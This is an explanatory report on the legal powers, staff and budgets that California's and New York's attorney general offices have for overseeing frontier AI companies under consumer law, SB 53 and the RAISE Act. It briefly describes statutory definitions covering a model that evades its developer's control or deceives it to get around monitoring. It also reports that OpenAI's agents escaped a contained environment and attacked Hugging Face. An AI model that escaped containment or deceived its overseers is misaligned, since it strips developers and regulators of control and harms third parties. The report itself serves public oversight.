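# Technical and staffing capacity of state attorney general offices to oversee frontier AI

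## What state attorneys general can demand of frontier AI companies

A state attorney general's office is the chief legal office of a US state. It advises state agencies, represents the state in court, and enforces consumer, charity and other laws on the public's behalf. That work now extends to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies build with very large computing budgets. Attorneys general can demand documents from these companies and sue them. California's investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, led to a lawsuit in 2026. How much oversight the offices can provide depends on their legal powers and on the staff, skills, money and information they have to use those powers.

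All 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories have an attorney general. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Governors appoint the attorneys general of Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, while Maine's legislature chooses by secret ballot and Tennessee's supreme court chooses in that state. NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do* lists criminal appeals, environmental enforcement, child support, utility regulation, antitrust, charitable trusts and victim compensation among the typical duties, so lawyers who could bring a case against an AI company have plenty of other work. One of the California office's consumer cases, against a manufacturer of surgical mesh, lasted a decade.

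### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. It is an attorney general's broadest power over AI companies because it covers almost any business that makes claims to the public. California's main statute is the Unfair Competition Law, and the companion False Advertising Law covers untrue or misleading statements meant to sell something.

The pelvic mesh case shows what the state has to prove. California sued Johnson & Johnson and its Ethicon subsidiaries for hiding the implants' risks, and the California Court of Appeal largely upheld the state's win in *The People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022). Under both statutes, the state must show that members of the public are "likely to be deceived", whether by a false statement or by a true but misleading one. The False Advertising Law also requires that the company knew the statement was misleading,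 or would have known with reasonable care. The trial judge applied the ordinary civil standard of proof, "more likely than not".

Courts usually judge a statement by how a reasonable consumer would understand it, but if a company aims it at a particular group, they judge it from that group's position. The audience therefore matters for safety claims, which are a company's public statements about how safe its model is or what precautions it takes. A chatbot advertisement addresses everyone, while a long technical report on a new model is mostly for researchers and business customers, who know more and may be harder to mislead. Johnson & Johnson made a similar argument about doctors, but it failed because the trial judge found that many doctors did not know the risks specific to mesh. An AI company could face the same difficulty if only its own staff have the full test results.

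The Unfair Competition Law also "borrows" violations of other laws, so a company that breaks another statute in the course of business may face a second claim under this one.

The 2026 text of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 17206* still sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. In the mesh case, the trial judge counted each misleading leaflet and each visit to the product website as a separate violation, finding 153,351 violations of one statute and 121,844 of the other. At $1,250 each, the penalties reached nearly $344 million. Penalties for a false safety claim on a popular web page might add up in the same way, although the appeal judges stressed that Johnson & Johnson had aimed its messages closely at patients and their doctors.

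### Investigative subpoenas

Before suing, an attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that many states call a civil investigative demand. California's version comes from *Government Code section 11180*, which is not specific to consumer law. It lets the head of any state department investigate subjects within the department's jurisdiction, and the attorney general heads the California Department of Justice.

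The California Legislature's *Government Code section 11181* lets the attorney general's office obtain business records and other writings, tangible things, testimony, and answers to written questions. At an AI company, that would include internal test results, emails about a launch date, and the minutes of safety meetings. The list does not mention requiring a company to run new tests or give state investigators a working model to experiment on. The office may share what it finds with prosecutors in other states responsible for investigating the same conduct, provided they keep it confidential. This helps with multistate investigations, in which several attorneys general pool work, staff, and evidence.

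In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that an attorney general can compel evidence without filing charges or opening formal proceedings. The case arose from the state attorney general's 1960 investigation of possible antitrust violations among concrete block makers. One company, Rocklite, ignored a subpoena for its records. Quoting an earlier federal case, the court compared the power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The court required that the office have authority to make the inquiry, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant.

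If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, California's *Government Code section 11187* allows the office to ask a superior court for an order, and a company that defies the order risks contempt. The company's lawyers can contest each step. Rocklite escaped its contempt finding because the state's papers lacked a required notice telling the employee who received them that he was receiving them on the corporation's behalf.

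Some recipients can also challenge a demand in federal court. In April 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centers, could do so without waiting for a state court to enforce the New Jersey attorney general's demand for donor information. Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* explains that the network had shown enough injury for its claim to proceed, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* adds that the justices did not decide whether the subpoena was valid. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) read the ruling more broadly, as a finding that the state had probably violated the First Amendment. To use the ruling, an AI company would need to show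 that a demand threatens protected speech or association, which is probably harder to argue for test logs than for a list of donors.

### Supervision of charities

Attorneys general also represent the public's interest in charitable assets. A charity has no shareholders to sue its managers if they misuse its money, so the state takes that role.

In a charity case, the state must show that the people in charge diverted assets from the charity's stated purpose or breached their duties of care and loyalty. It does not have to show that anyone deceived a customer. California charities must register with the attorney general and file regular financial reports, so the office already has some information before it requests more. To check whether a charity is following the purposes in its founding documents, the attorney general can also order trustees, officers and others to testify under oath and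 produce their books.

Among frontier AI developers, the power to supervise charities matters mainly for OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and is still controlled by a nonprofit foundation. This power is the background to the memorandum of 27 October 2025, in which OpenAI made commitments to California's attorney general about its restructuring. Charity supervision gives the attorney general no similar leverage over Google or any other developer without a charitable parent.

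### SB 53, California's frontier AI law

A few states, including Texas, have gone further and passed AI statutes. New York's RAISE Act, aimed at frontier AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. The enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), is narrower in several places than summaries suggest.

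A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

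The Act is chiefly about catastrophic risk, and it defines the term tightly: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
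- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice falls outside this definition, though it may still raise a consumer protection problem.

A large developer must write and publish a safety framework, a document explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Act lists ten topics for it to cover, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

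The developer must also comply with what it has written. It largely chooses the content itself, because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis that legislative staff prepared for the final votes. An attorney general who enforces this duty holds the developer to its own wording, which is harder to breach when it is loose.

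Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers must include only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models, is enough if it contains this information.

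Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, so it should still exist if the attorney general later subpoenas it.

**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within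 24 hours.

The 15-day reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office may pass incident reports to other state agencies, but the Act does not require it to send them to the attorney general. Both kinds of document are exempt from public records requests.

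**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual, anonymized report on the employee disclosures the office has reviewed.

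The whistleblower protections cover only the small group of employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors from this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach.

**Penalties.** When the bill became law, the Governor of California (2025) announced a civil penalty for noncompliance, enforceable by the attorney general's office. Under the enacted text, only a large frontier developer can owe it. There are four grounds:

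- failing to publish or transmit a required document
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement
- failing to report an incident
- failing to follow its own framework

Penalties depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Retaliating against a whistleblower is not grounds for these penalties, because whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code and employees enforce them through their own lawsuits.

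What the state must prove depends on the alleged violation. It can easily show that a required report is missing. Proving that a statement was false is harder, and in one respect harder than under consumer law, because the statement must be materially false or misleading and the company is not liable if it spoke in good faith and reasonably under the circumstances. To prove that a company broke its own framework, the office must find out what the company did internally and compare that with what it promised.

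SB 53 contains no subpoena power. The attorney general would presumably use the general subpoena power in the Government Code, since enforcing the Act brings the subject within the office's jurisdiction. Earlier versions of the bill required independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given the office outside technical findings to use. Legislators removed that requirement, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

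Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so if the office lacks the means to bring a case, nobody else can. Under consumer law, by contrast, district attorneys can also bring cases under the Unfair Competition Law, with the same investigative powers, as the California Attorney General has confirmed in a formal opinion. Private citizens who have lost money can sue under that law as well.

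### The four parts of capacity

An office's capacity consists of lawyers, technical skill, money, and access to company information. A surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. California won the mesh case, which required all four.

Lawyers draft subpoenas, argue over their scope, question witnesses and try the case. The 2022 appeal decision lists seven lawyers under the attorney general for the appeal alone.

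*Technical skill* is the ability to understand the product and judge its maker's claims. The office can employ technologists (staff with engineering, data or security skills who work alongside the lawyers) or turn to outside experts. At the mesh trial it called two surgeons who treat mesh complications and a pathologist who had examined about 500 mesh samples taken from patients. The equivalent for AI would be people who can tell whether a model evaluation supports the company's conclusion. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". According to NAAG, offices also draw on networks of technology specialists in universities and nonprofit organizations.

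*Money* pays for both kinds of people and for the years a case can take. Johnson & Johnson and the state agreed to pause the time limits for suing in October 2012, the state sued in 2016, and the appeal was decided in 2022. According to the legislative analysis of SB 53, the Department of Justice's costs were unknown but potentially significant, and would be at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if the department hired enforcement staff.

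*Access to company information* depends on what records exist and whether the office can get them. The California Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2023), filed when Johnson & Johnson asked the US Supreme Court to hear its case, describes how a forensic accountant calculated the number of violations from the company's own data. The total was probably too low because the company lacked data for some periods. The state also had no evidence of what sales representatives had said to doctors in person, so the appeal judges struck out nearly $42 million in penalties for those conversations, even though the state had shown that the company trained its sales staff to give misleading information.

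## California's AI staff and budget

The California Department of Justice has about 6,100 positions, but few appear to be specifically for AI. The clearest example is a team of eight that the Governor proposed in early 2026 to enforce SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has also announced an AI accountability program, but there is no published figure for its staff or cost.

Most of the California Department of Justice does work unrelated to AI. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the Governor proposed 6,093 positions and $1.3 billion for the department for the fiscal year that began on 1 July 2026. Of that, $691 million was for legal services, and the rest was for law enforcement and the division that runs the state's criminal history database.

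The California Department of Justice's *2025 SLAA Report* (2025) gives a slightly lower total, "nearly 6,000 authorized positions", and mentions information technology specialists among the staff. The department therefore has technical staff, but running a database requires different skills from judging a safety test of an AI model. Authorized positions can also be vacant, so the department probably employs fewer people than either total.

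### The sections that deal with AI companies

The lawyers most likely to face an AI company work in the Division of Public Rights. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists twelve sections in this division. Three matter most for frontier AI, and the others cover subjects such as the environment, police practices and tribal affairs.

The Consumer Protection Section, which includes the office's privacy unit, handles deceptive business practices. The department planned to put its SB 53 staff there. The Charitable Trusts Section supervises nonprofits, so work on OpenAI's restructuring would naturally fall to it. The Antitrust Section handles competition, and since 2023 the state has given the department $8 million a year for antitrust cases in three industries, including technology.

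The committee's agenda gives no headcount for any of these sections, and there appears to be no public count of the lawyers in the privacy unit or the charity section. Outsiders can see how many positions the office requests for each new law, but not how many experienced lawyers it could move onto an AI case.

### The cost estimate for SB 53

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, the department expected it to cost about $1.1 million in 2025-26 and $2 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The money would pay for outside consultants and eight positions, a mix of attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department told the committee that it could not absorb these costs and could carry out the bill only if the legislature provided more money.

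That estimate was for the version of 17 July 2025, which gave the attorney general more to do than the final Act does.

| Attorney general's duty in the version the department priced | What happened to it in the final Act |
|---|---|
| Set up a channel for reports of critical safety incidents | Went to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Review the incident reports | Went to the Office of Emergency Services |
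| Publish an annual report on incidents, whistleblowers and audits | Narrowed to whistleblowers |
| Receive summaries of independent audits from 2030 | Disappeared along with the audits |
| Update the definition of a large developer by regulation | Disappeared |
| Sue developers for penalties | Stayed with the attorney general |

The Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use, which the earlier version would have required large developers to publish.

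These changes came too late for the bill's cost analysis to include the emergency office, as the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review later noted. The Governor's 2026 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the office to set up the two reporting channels.

The Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) records the attorney general's request for eight permanent positions, at $2.204 million in 2026-27 and $2.137 million a year after that. The staff would review whistleblower complaints, publish the annual report and enforce the Act. The department also requested $250,000 for outside consultants with "deep technical expertise".

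Neither committee explained why a narrower job needed the same number of people. Perhaps the department had never expected incident reports to take much time. The eight people can now spend more of their time on investigations than the August estimate implied, but they lose the incident reports as a regular source of leads.

The Governor's proposed funding began in 2026-27, six months after the Act took effect, although the August estimate had included $1.1 million for 2025-26. The office had said it could not do the SB 53 work without new funds, and it is unclear how it paid for that work between January and June 2026.

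### SB 69, the bill to build AI expertise

The SB 53 positions are only for that law. SB 69, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have built AI knowledge across the department.

California's SB 69 would have required the attorney general to run a program with a designated team for AI law and policy (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 69*, 2025). The office would have had to recruit or train legal and technical staff and work with universities, civil rights organizations, technical experts and other state agencies. From July 2027, it would also have had to send the legislature an annual public report on its AI work, with recommendations for further safeguards.

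McNerney argued that state institutions lacked the capacity and expertise to understand the technology fully. The committee's analyst pointed out that legislators were considering many bills that would have the attorney general enforce new AI rules, on subjects from price-fixing algorithms to companion chatbots, and that the office's staff would have to apply those rules to unfamiliar products.

One supporter, the Transparency Coalition.ai, warned that without its own experts the department could fall behind the companies and become unable to hold AI systems accountable. The Consumer Federation of America's *SB 69 Letter of Support* (2025) emphasized money to hire technologists and cited the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's view that technologists strengthen investigations and help analyze algorithms for harm. The argument is plausible, but neither group pointed to a case that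 California had lost because it lacked a technologist.

The department estimated that SB 69 would cost $3.8 million in 2025-26 and $7 million a year afterwards, for 28 positions. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) shows that these positions would have gone to the Public Rights Division, the Criminal Law Division, the Office of General Counsel and the department's operations staff. The estimate also included outside consultants to advise and train the new AI staff. As with SB 53, the department said that it could not implement the bill without extra money.

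SB 69 had almost no visible opponents. LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025) shows that it passed the Senate 35 to 0 and cleared two Assembly committees without a vote against. On 20 August 2025 the Assembly Committee on Appropriations placed it on the suspense file, where the committee considers costly bills together. Nine days later the committee held the bill, and it went no further. The committee did not have to give a reason, but cost is the most likely one, since nobody had formally opposed the bill.

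### The AI accountability program

Bonta went ahead with hiring plans without SB 69. By November 2025 he had announced that he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Cease and colleagues describe.

In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that his office was "beefing up" its in-house knowledge through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The office was also investigating sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot.

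The program sounds much like the one in SB 69, but the interview did not include a budget, number of staff or completion date. Reuters also reported that legislators were considering a bill to require the office to establish such a program. Unless such a bill becomes law, a future attorney general could presumably end Bonta's program at their own discretion.

There appears to be no public record of anyone filling the AI expert or technologist jobs, though the office may have filled them without an announcement. The IT specialists in the SB 53 estimate could be some of the promised technologists, since the department has not explained how the two plans fit together.

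The department's request for money to enforce a different law, the California AI Transparency Act, gives a better idea of its skills in early 2026. The act, as amended by AB 853, requires companies to disclose when AI has created or altered images, video and audio. The department said it lacked the legal and technical resources to evaluate these disclosures, detect violations and investigate deceptive AI practices at the scale the law required. The Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety published that statement in April, two months after Bonta described the new program. The department had a reason to stress what it lacked because it was asking for money, and labels on AI images are a different subject from frontier safety. Even so, checking whether a picture carries the right label is probably easier than checking a company's tests for bioweapons risk.

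Bonta's public statements have since become more urgent. In late September, he called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office" and "all hands on deck" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). By then, his office was examining an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An attorney general can quickly move lawyers from other cases to a priority, but reassigning lawyers does not give the office staff who understand how the agents escaped.

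### What the 2026-27 budget funded

The Assembly and Senate subcommittees both left the SB 53 request open when their staff reviewed it in spring 2026. The *Criminal Justice and Judicial Branch* chapter of the final California State Budget lists about $1.4 billion in total funding for the department. Money for new AI laws is in a single $13.5 million item that also covers new laws on public safety and consumer protection. The chapter does not divide the item by bill, so it does not show whether the SB 53 team received its eight positions.

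Planned funding for later years seems to have changed after the Governor's original proposal. For 2029-30, that proposal requested money from the General Fund, the state's main account, for two laws. It included about $2.1 million for SB 53 and about $2.6 million for AB 1071, which addresses racial discrimination in criminal cases. These requests total $4.7 million, but the final item includes only $2.5 million from the General Fund for that year. If the chapter's dates are exact, at least one request must have shrunk, ended early or moved to another fund. The $2.5 million would cover the SB 53 request, but not both.

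The chapter has no separate item for the AI accountability program and lists no money for monitoring OpenAI's commitments to the attorney general. The only charity-related item among the department's significant budget changes is $260,000 for IT support for the state's registry of charities.

Some of the office's AI work, including the AB 853 request, depends on a fund that is nearly empty. The Unfair Competition Law Fund receives penalties and settlements from consumer cases, which the attorney general can use for further consumer investigations. In 2024-25 and 2025-26, the state borrowed $280 million from it to support the General Fund. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review reported a projected balance of $216 million at the end of 2024-25 but only $1.9 million in 2026-27, which is less than the SB 53 team costs in one year. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027-28 but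 has no fixed deadline. Until then, the fund has little reserve for an AI case that unexpectedly needs expensive experts.

The SB 53 request avoided this problem by relying on the General Fund. In its February review, however, the Legislative Analyst's Office warned that the state's multiyear deficits left "no capacity for new ongoing commitments".

### How large the SB 53 team would be

The eight positions would be about 0.13 percent of the department's total, and adding the four for AB 853 would bring the share to 0.2 percent. The SB 53 request for 2026-27 was 0.17 percent of the department's proposed spending.

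For comparison, the department also asked in May 2026 for 16 extra antitrust positions in 2026-27, at a cost of $4.1 million, according to Eichelberger (2026), in *Calif. DOJ wants to add 16 limited-term positions to antitrust staff*. The number would rise to 34 the following year and fall to 23 by 2029-30. The table compares this request with the others, with the cost per position rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

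| Request | Positions | Cost in the year shown | Cost per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, attorney general (2026-27) | 8 | $2.204 million | $276,000 |
| SB 53, Office of Emergency Services (2026-27) | 2 | $618,000 | $309,000 |
| AB 853, AI content disclosures (2026-27) | 4 | $1.21 million | $303,000 |
| Antitrust (2026-27) | 16 | $4.1 million | $256,000 |
| Antitrust (2027-28) | 34 | $8.6 million | $253,000 |
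| SB 69, AI expertise (2026-27, not enacted) | 28 | $7 million | $250,000 |

The cost per position covers consultants and other expenses as well as pay. Without the $250,000 for consultants, the SB 53 figure falls to about $244,000, so the state was planning to spend roughly as much on each SB 53 position as on each antitrust position. However, the antitrust request was for twice as many positions in its first year and more than four times as many in its second.

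The SB 53 team does have the advantage of permanent positions. The antitrust positions are for a limited term, so their staff may leave in a few years and take what they have learned with them.

The state's antitrust chief said the extra funding would let the office hire more talent (Wilts, 2026, *California antitrust unit poised to hire more attorneys under governor's budget*). The final California State Budget includes $14.3 million for antitrust in 2026-27, well above the $4.1 million for the 16 positions, but it does not show how many people the larger sum pays for. It presents the money as a response to the federal government's retreat from antitrust enforcement.

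Lawsuits against the federal government take up far more of the department's time. Staff spent 92,212 hours on them in 2024-25, equivalent to about 50 full-time employees. The department filed 73 of these cases between January 2025 and the adoption of the state's 2026-27 budget. That budget provides about $28 million to continue the work, nearly 13 times the SB 53 request. The Public Rights Division handles some of these cases, so they may need the same managers and experienced lawyers as AI investigations.

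The $250,000 for SB 53 consultants would also buy little expert time. For a law on social media warning labels, the department expected computer science experts to charge $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more. At those rates, $250,000 buys 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of one expert's full-time work. That might be enough to review one company's test results closely, but a contested case in which experts write reports and testify could use it up quickly.

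A staffing request to fight illegal online gambling gives a rough idea of how many cases the team could handle. The department asked for two attorneys and a legal secretary, and expected them to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. At that rate, eight people could handle three to five cases at a time. The number for SB 53 is probably lower, because the team must also handle whistleblower complaints and the annual report, and some of its members would be analysts or IT specialists who cannot argue in court.

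## Staff and technology units in New York, Texas and smaller offices

The New York attorney general's office has a technology bureau, a data team and, since November 2026, an AI unit. A separate state agency will collect safety reports from AI companies. Texas relies on a privacy team and a general AI law. In smaller states, the same two or three lawyers may handle privacy, data breaches and AI.

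### New York's technology bureau and data team

The New York attorney general's office has less than a third as many staff as the California department, although California's total also covers a large law enforcement arm. The New York office's 2023 job advertisement, *Director of Research & Analytics*, put its staff at more than 1,800, and a recruitment profile from the office gives more than 1,700, including over 650 assistant attorneys general.

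The Bureau of Internet and Technology has the most experience with technology companies. It belongs to the office's Economic Justice Division and enforces civil laws on privacy, data security, online fraud and child safety. Another job advertisement, the Office of the New York State Attorney General's *Research Analyst* (2025), lists AI among the bureau's recent subjects, along with cryptocurrency, spyware and violent extremism on social media. The analyst would draft subpoenas, study documents that companies hand over and build datasets, for $72,315 a year. Software engineering experience was "a plus" but not required.

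There appears to be no public count of the bureau's lawyers. In early 2025 the Office of the New York State Attorney General offered them between $84,559 and $176,665 a year, according to its *Assistant Attorney General* advertisement.

Most of the New York office's technical staff work in its Research and Analytics Department. In August 2023 this was a team of ten data scientists, analysts and technologists who reported through their director to the attorney general's chief of staff. They support investigations on any subject, write public reports and help distribute settlement money. The team's size may have changed since. The office was still recruiting for it in late 2025, when it advertised a data scientist job at $115,228 (Office of the New York State Attorney General, *Data Scientist*, 2025), and in May 2026, when it sought a data analyst who might mainly support its chief economist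 (Office of the New York State Attorney General, 2026).

Ten technical staff is more than many states have, but they are probably better prepared to count how many people saw a misleading claim, as California had to do in the mesh case, than to judge a test for bioweapons risk. The 2023 advertisement required experience with Python, SQL and applied statistics, and preferred candidates who also understood data privacy and security, but it did not mention building or testing AI models.

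### The ASSET Unit

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, propose new policies and give technical help to investigators across the office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

Frontier safety is only part of the unit's job. It will also help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made or altered with AI. It will also cover privacy, cybersecurity and online scams. These other subjects produce complaints from identifiable victims, so they could easily take up most of a small unit's time.

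James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that hiring was underway about six weeks before the Act takes effect. James's office does not appear to have published the unit's budget, its size, or how many of its staff will be technologists.

In September 2026 the office also publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, so these workers would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

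### How the RAISE Act divides the work

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They brought the Act close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same duty on large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

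The main differences lie in administration. New York's Act creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. This is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and it has four main jobs:

- registering large frontier developers, which must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts and renew it every two years
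- receiving reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and quarterly summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models
- making rules to carry out the Act
- charging large developers a share of its running costs

The rulemaking power is a substantial addition. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that California's SB 53 gives no comparable power to the agency that runs it. DIGIT could, for example, require companies to publish more information after an incident, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new law to do so.

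DIGIT itself, however, can punish companies only over registration and fees. The attorney general has to sue to enforce the safety duties. The table shows this division of powers after the March 2026 amendments.

| Breach by a large frontier developer | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to file or correct a disclosure statement | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
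| Failing to pay its share of DIGIT's costs | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day plus the amount owed |
| Failing to publish or send a required safety document | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Breaking its own safety framework | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
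| Making a false statement about following its framework | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Making a false statement about catastrophic risk | Unclear | Unclear |

The two bodies may overlap on registration. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the attorney general can sue over certain missing documents, including disclosure statements.

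The last row of the table matters most for safety claims. The Act forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) finds no provision for enforcing that ban. Wiley's list of grounds for a lawsuit fits this reading, since the only false statements it mentions are about a developer's framework. But EconoTimes reports that the attorney general can sue over both kinds of statement. No court has ruled on this, because the Act is not yet in force.

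Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, although its own tests showed that it could. If Davis Polk is right, the attorney general could not seek a RAISE Act penalty for that statement alone. The office could still sue under New York's consumer protection law, section 349 of the General Business Law, or under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated fraud or illegality in business. It would have to meet the requirements of those laws, and the penalty for each violation of the consumer law is much lower than under the RAISE Act.

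There is another gap, which SB 53 shares: smaller developers must report incidents but face no penalty under the Act if they fail to.

The attorney general also depends on DIGIT for information. DIGIT may pass incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, but it does not have to. California's attorney general depends on the state's disaster agency in the same way. In New York the two offices are also politically separate, since the governor chooses the head of the Department of Financial Services and voters elect the attorney general. Hochul and James appeared together in September 2026 to promote the Act, so they seem likely to cooperate for now. If their successors do not get along, the attorney general's lawyers may have to subpoena a company for information that another state office already holds.

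### Staff and money for the new oversight office

DIGIT had almost no staff three months before the Act was due to take effect. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits DIGIT's work of registering companies and writing rules, but the office will also need people who can tell whether a risk assessment's conclusions follow from the tests.

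The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 for large developers. There is no public figure for its total staff.

The Department of Financial Services (DFS) has built up a technology team before. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, acting superintendent Asrow (2026) told legislators that the department had tripled the staff of its virtual currency team over four years. In that time the team issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. The department has also regulated cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade. But it has long supervised financial businesses, many of which it licenses, and frontier AI developers are new to it. Asrow described DIGIT as a "stand-alone office supported by DFS" with a broad remit over digital safety, so it may not work only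 on frontier AI.

Company fees give DIGIT steadier funding than California's SB 53 team, which depends on the state's General Fund. The fees cover the oversight office's operating expenses, according to DWT, but do not appear to pay for the attorney general's lawyers. New York could therefore have a well-funded office that finds violations but an ASSET Unit that cannot afford to take many of them to court.

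In November 2026, Governor Hochul established the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, whose researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether they can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Its research might help investigators decide what to look for in a company's test results, but it is unclear whether its staff will assist with particular investigations.

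The New York attorney general's lawyers may also have to defend the RAISE Act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a federal task force to challenge state AI laws. The office ordinarily defends the state in court, so a federal lawsuit over the Act would probably take time from some of the lawyers who understand it best.

### Does the Act give officials too much discretion?

*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the version of the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. It argued that the bill left the attorney general to decide which risks were "unreasonable", without examples, metrics or probability thresholds, and that legislators and the public would have little say after it became law. It also quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that has supported AI regulation,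 who found some key definitions overly broad or unclear.

This objection is more serious when an office has few technical staff, because the office would struggle to apply a vague standard consistently and companies would struggle to predict what it would do.

Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, replied that the bill wrote into law what many large companies had already promised. It applied only to the largest developers and the most severe risks. These points address the complaint about scope better than the one about discretion, because the companies' promises did not define an unreasonable risk either.

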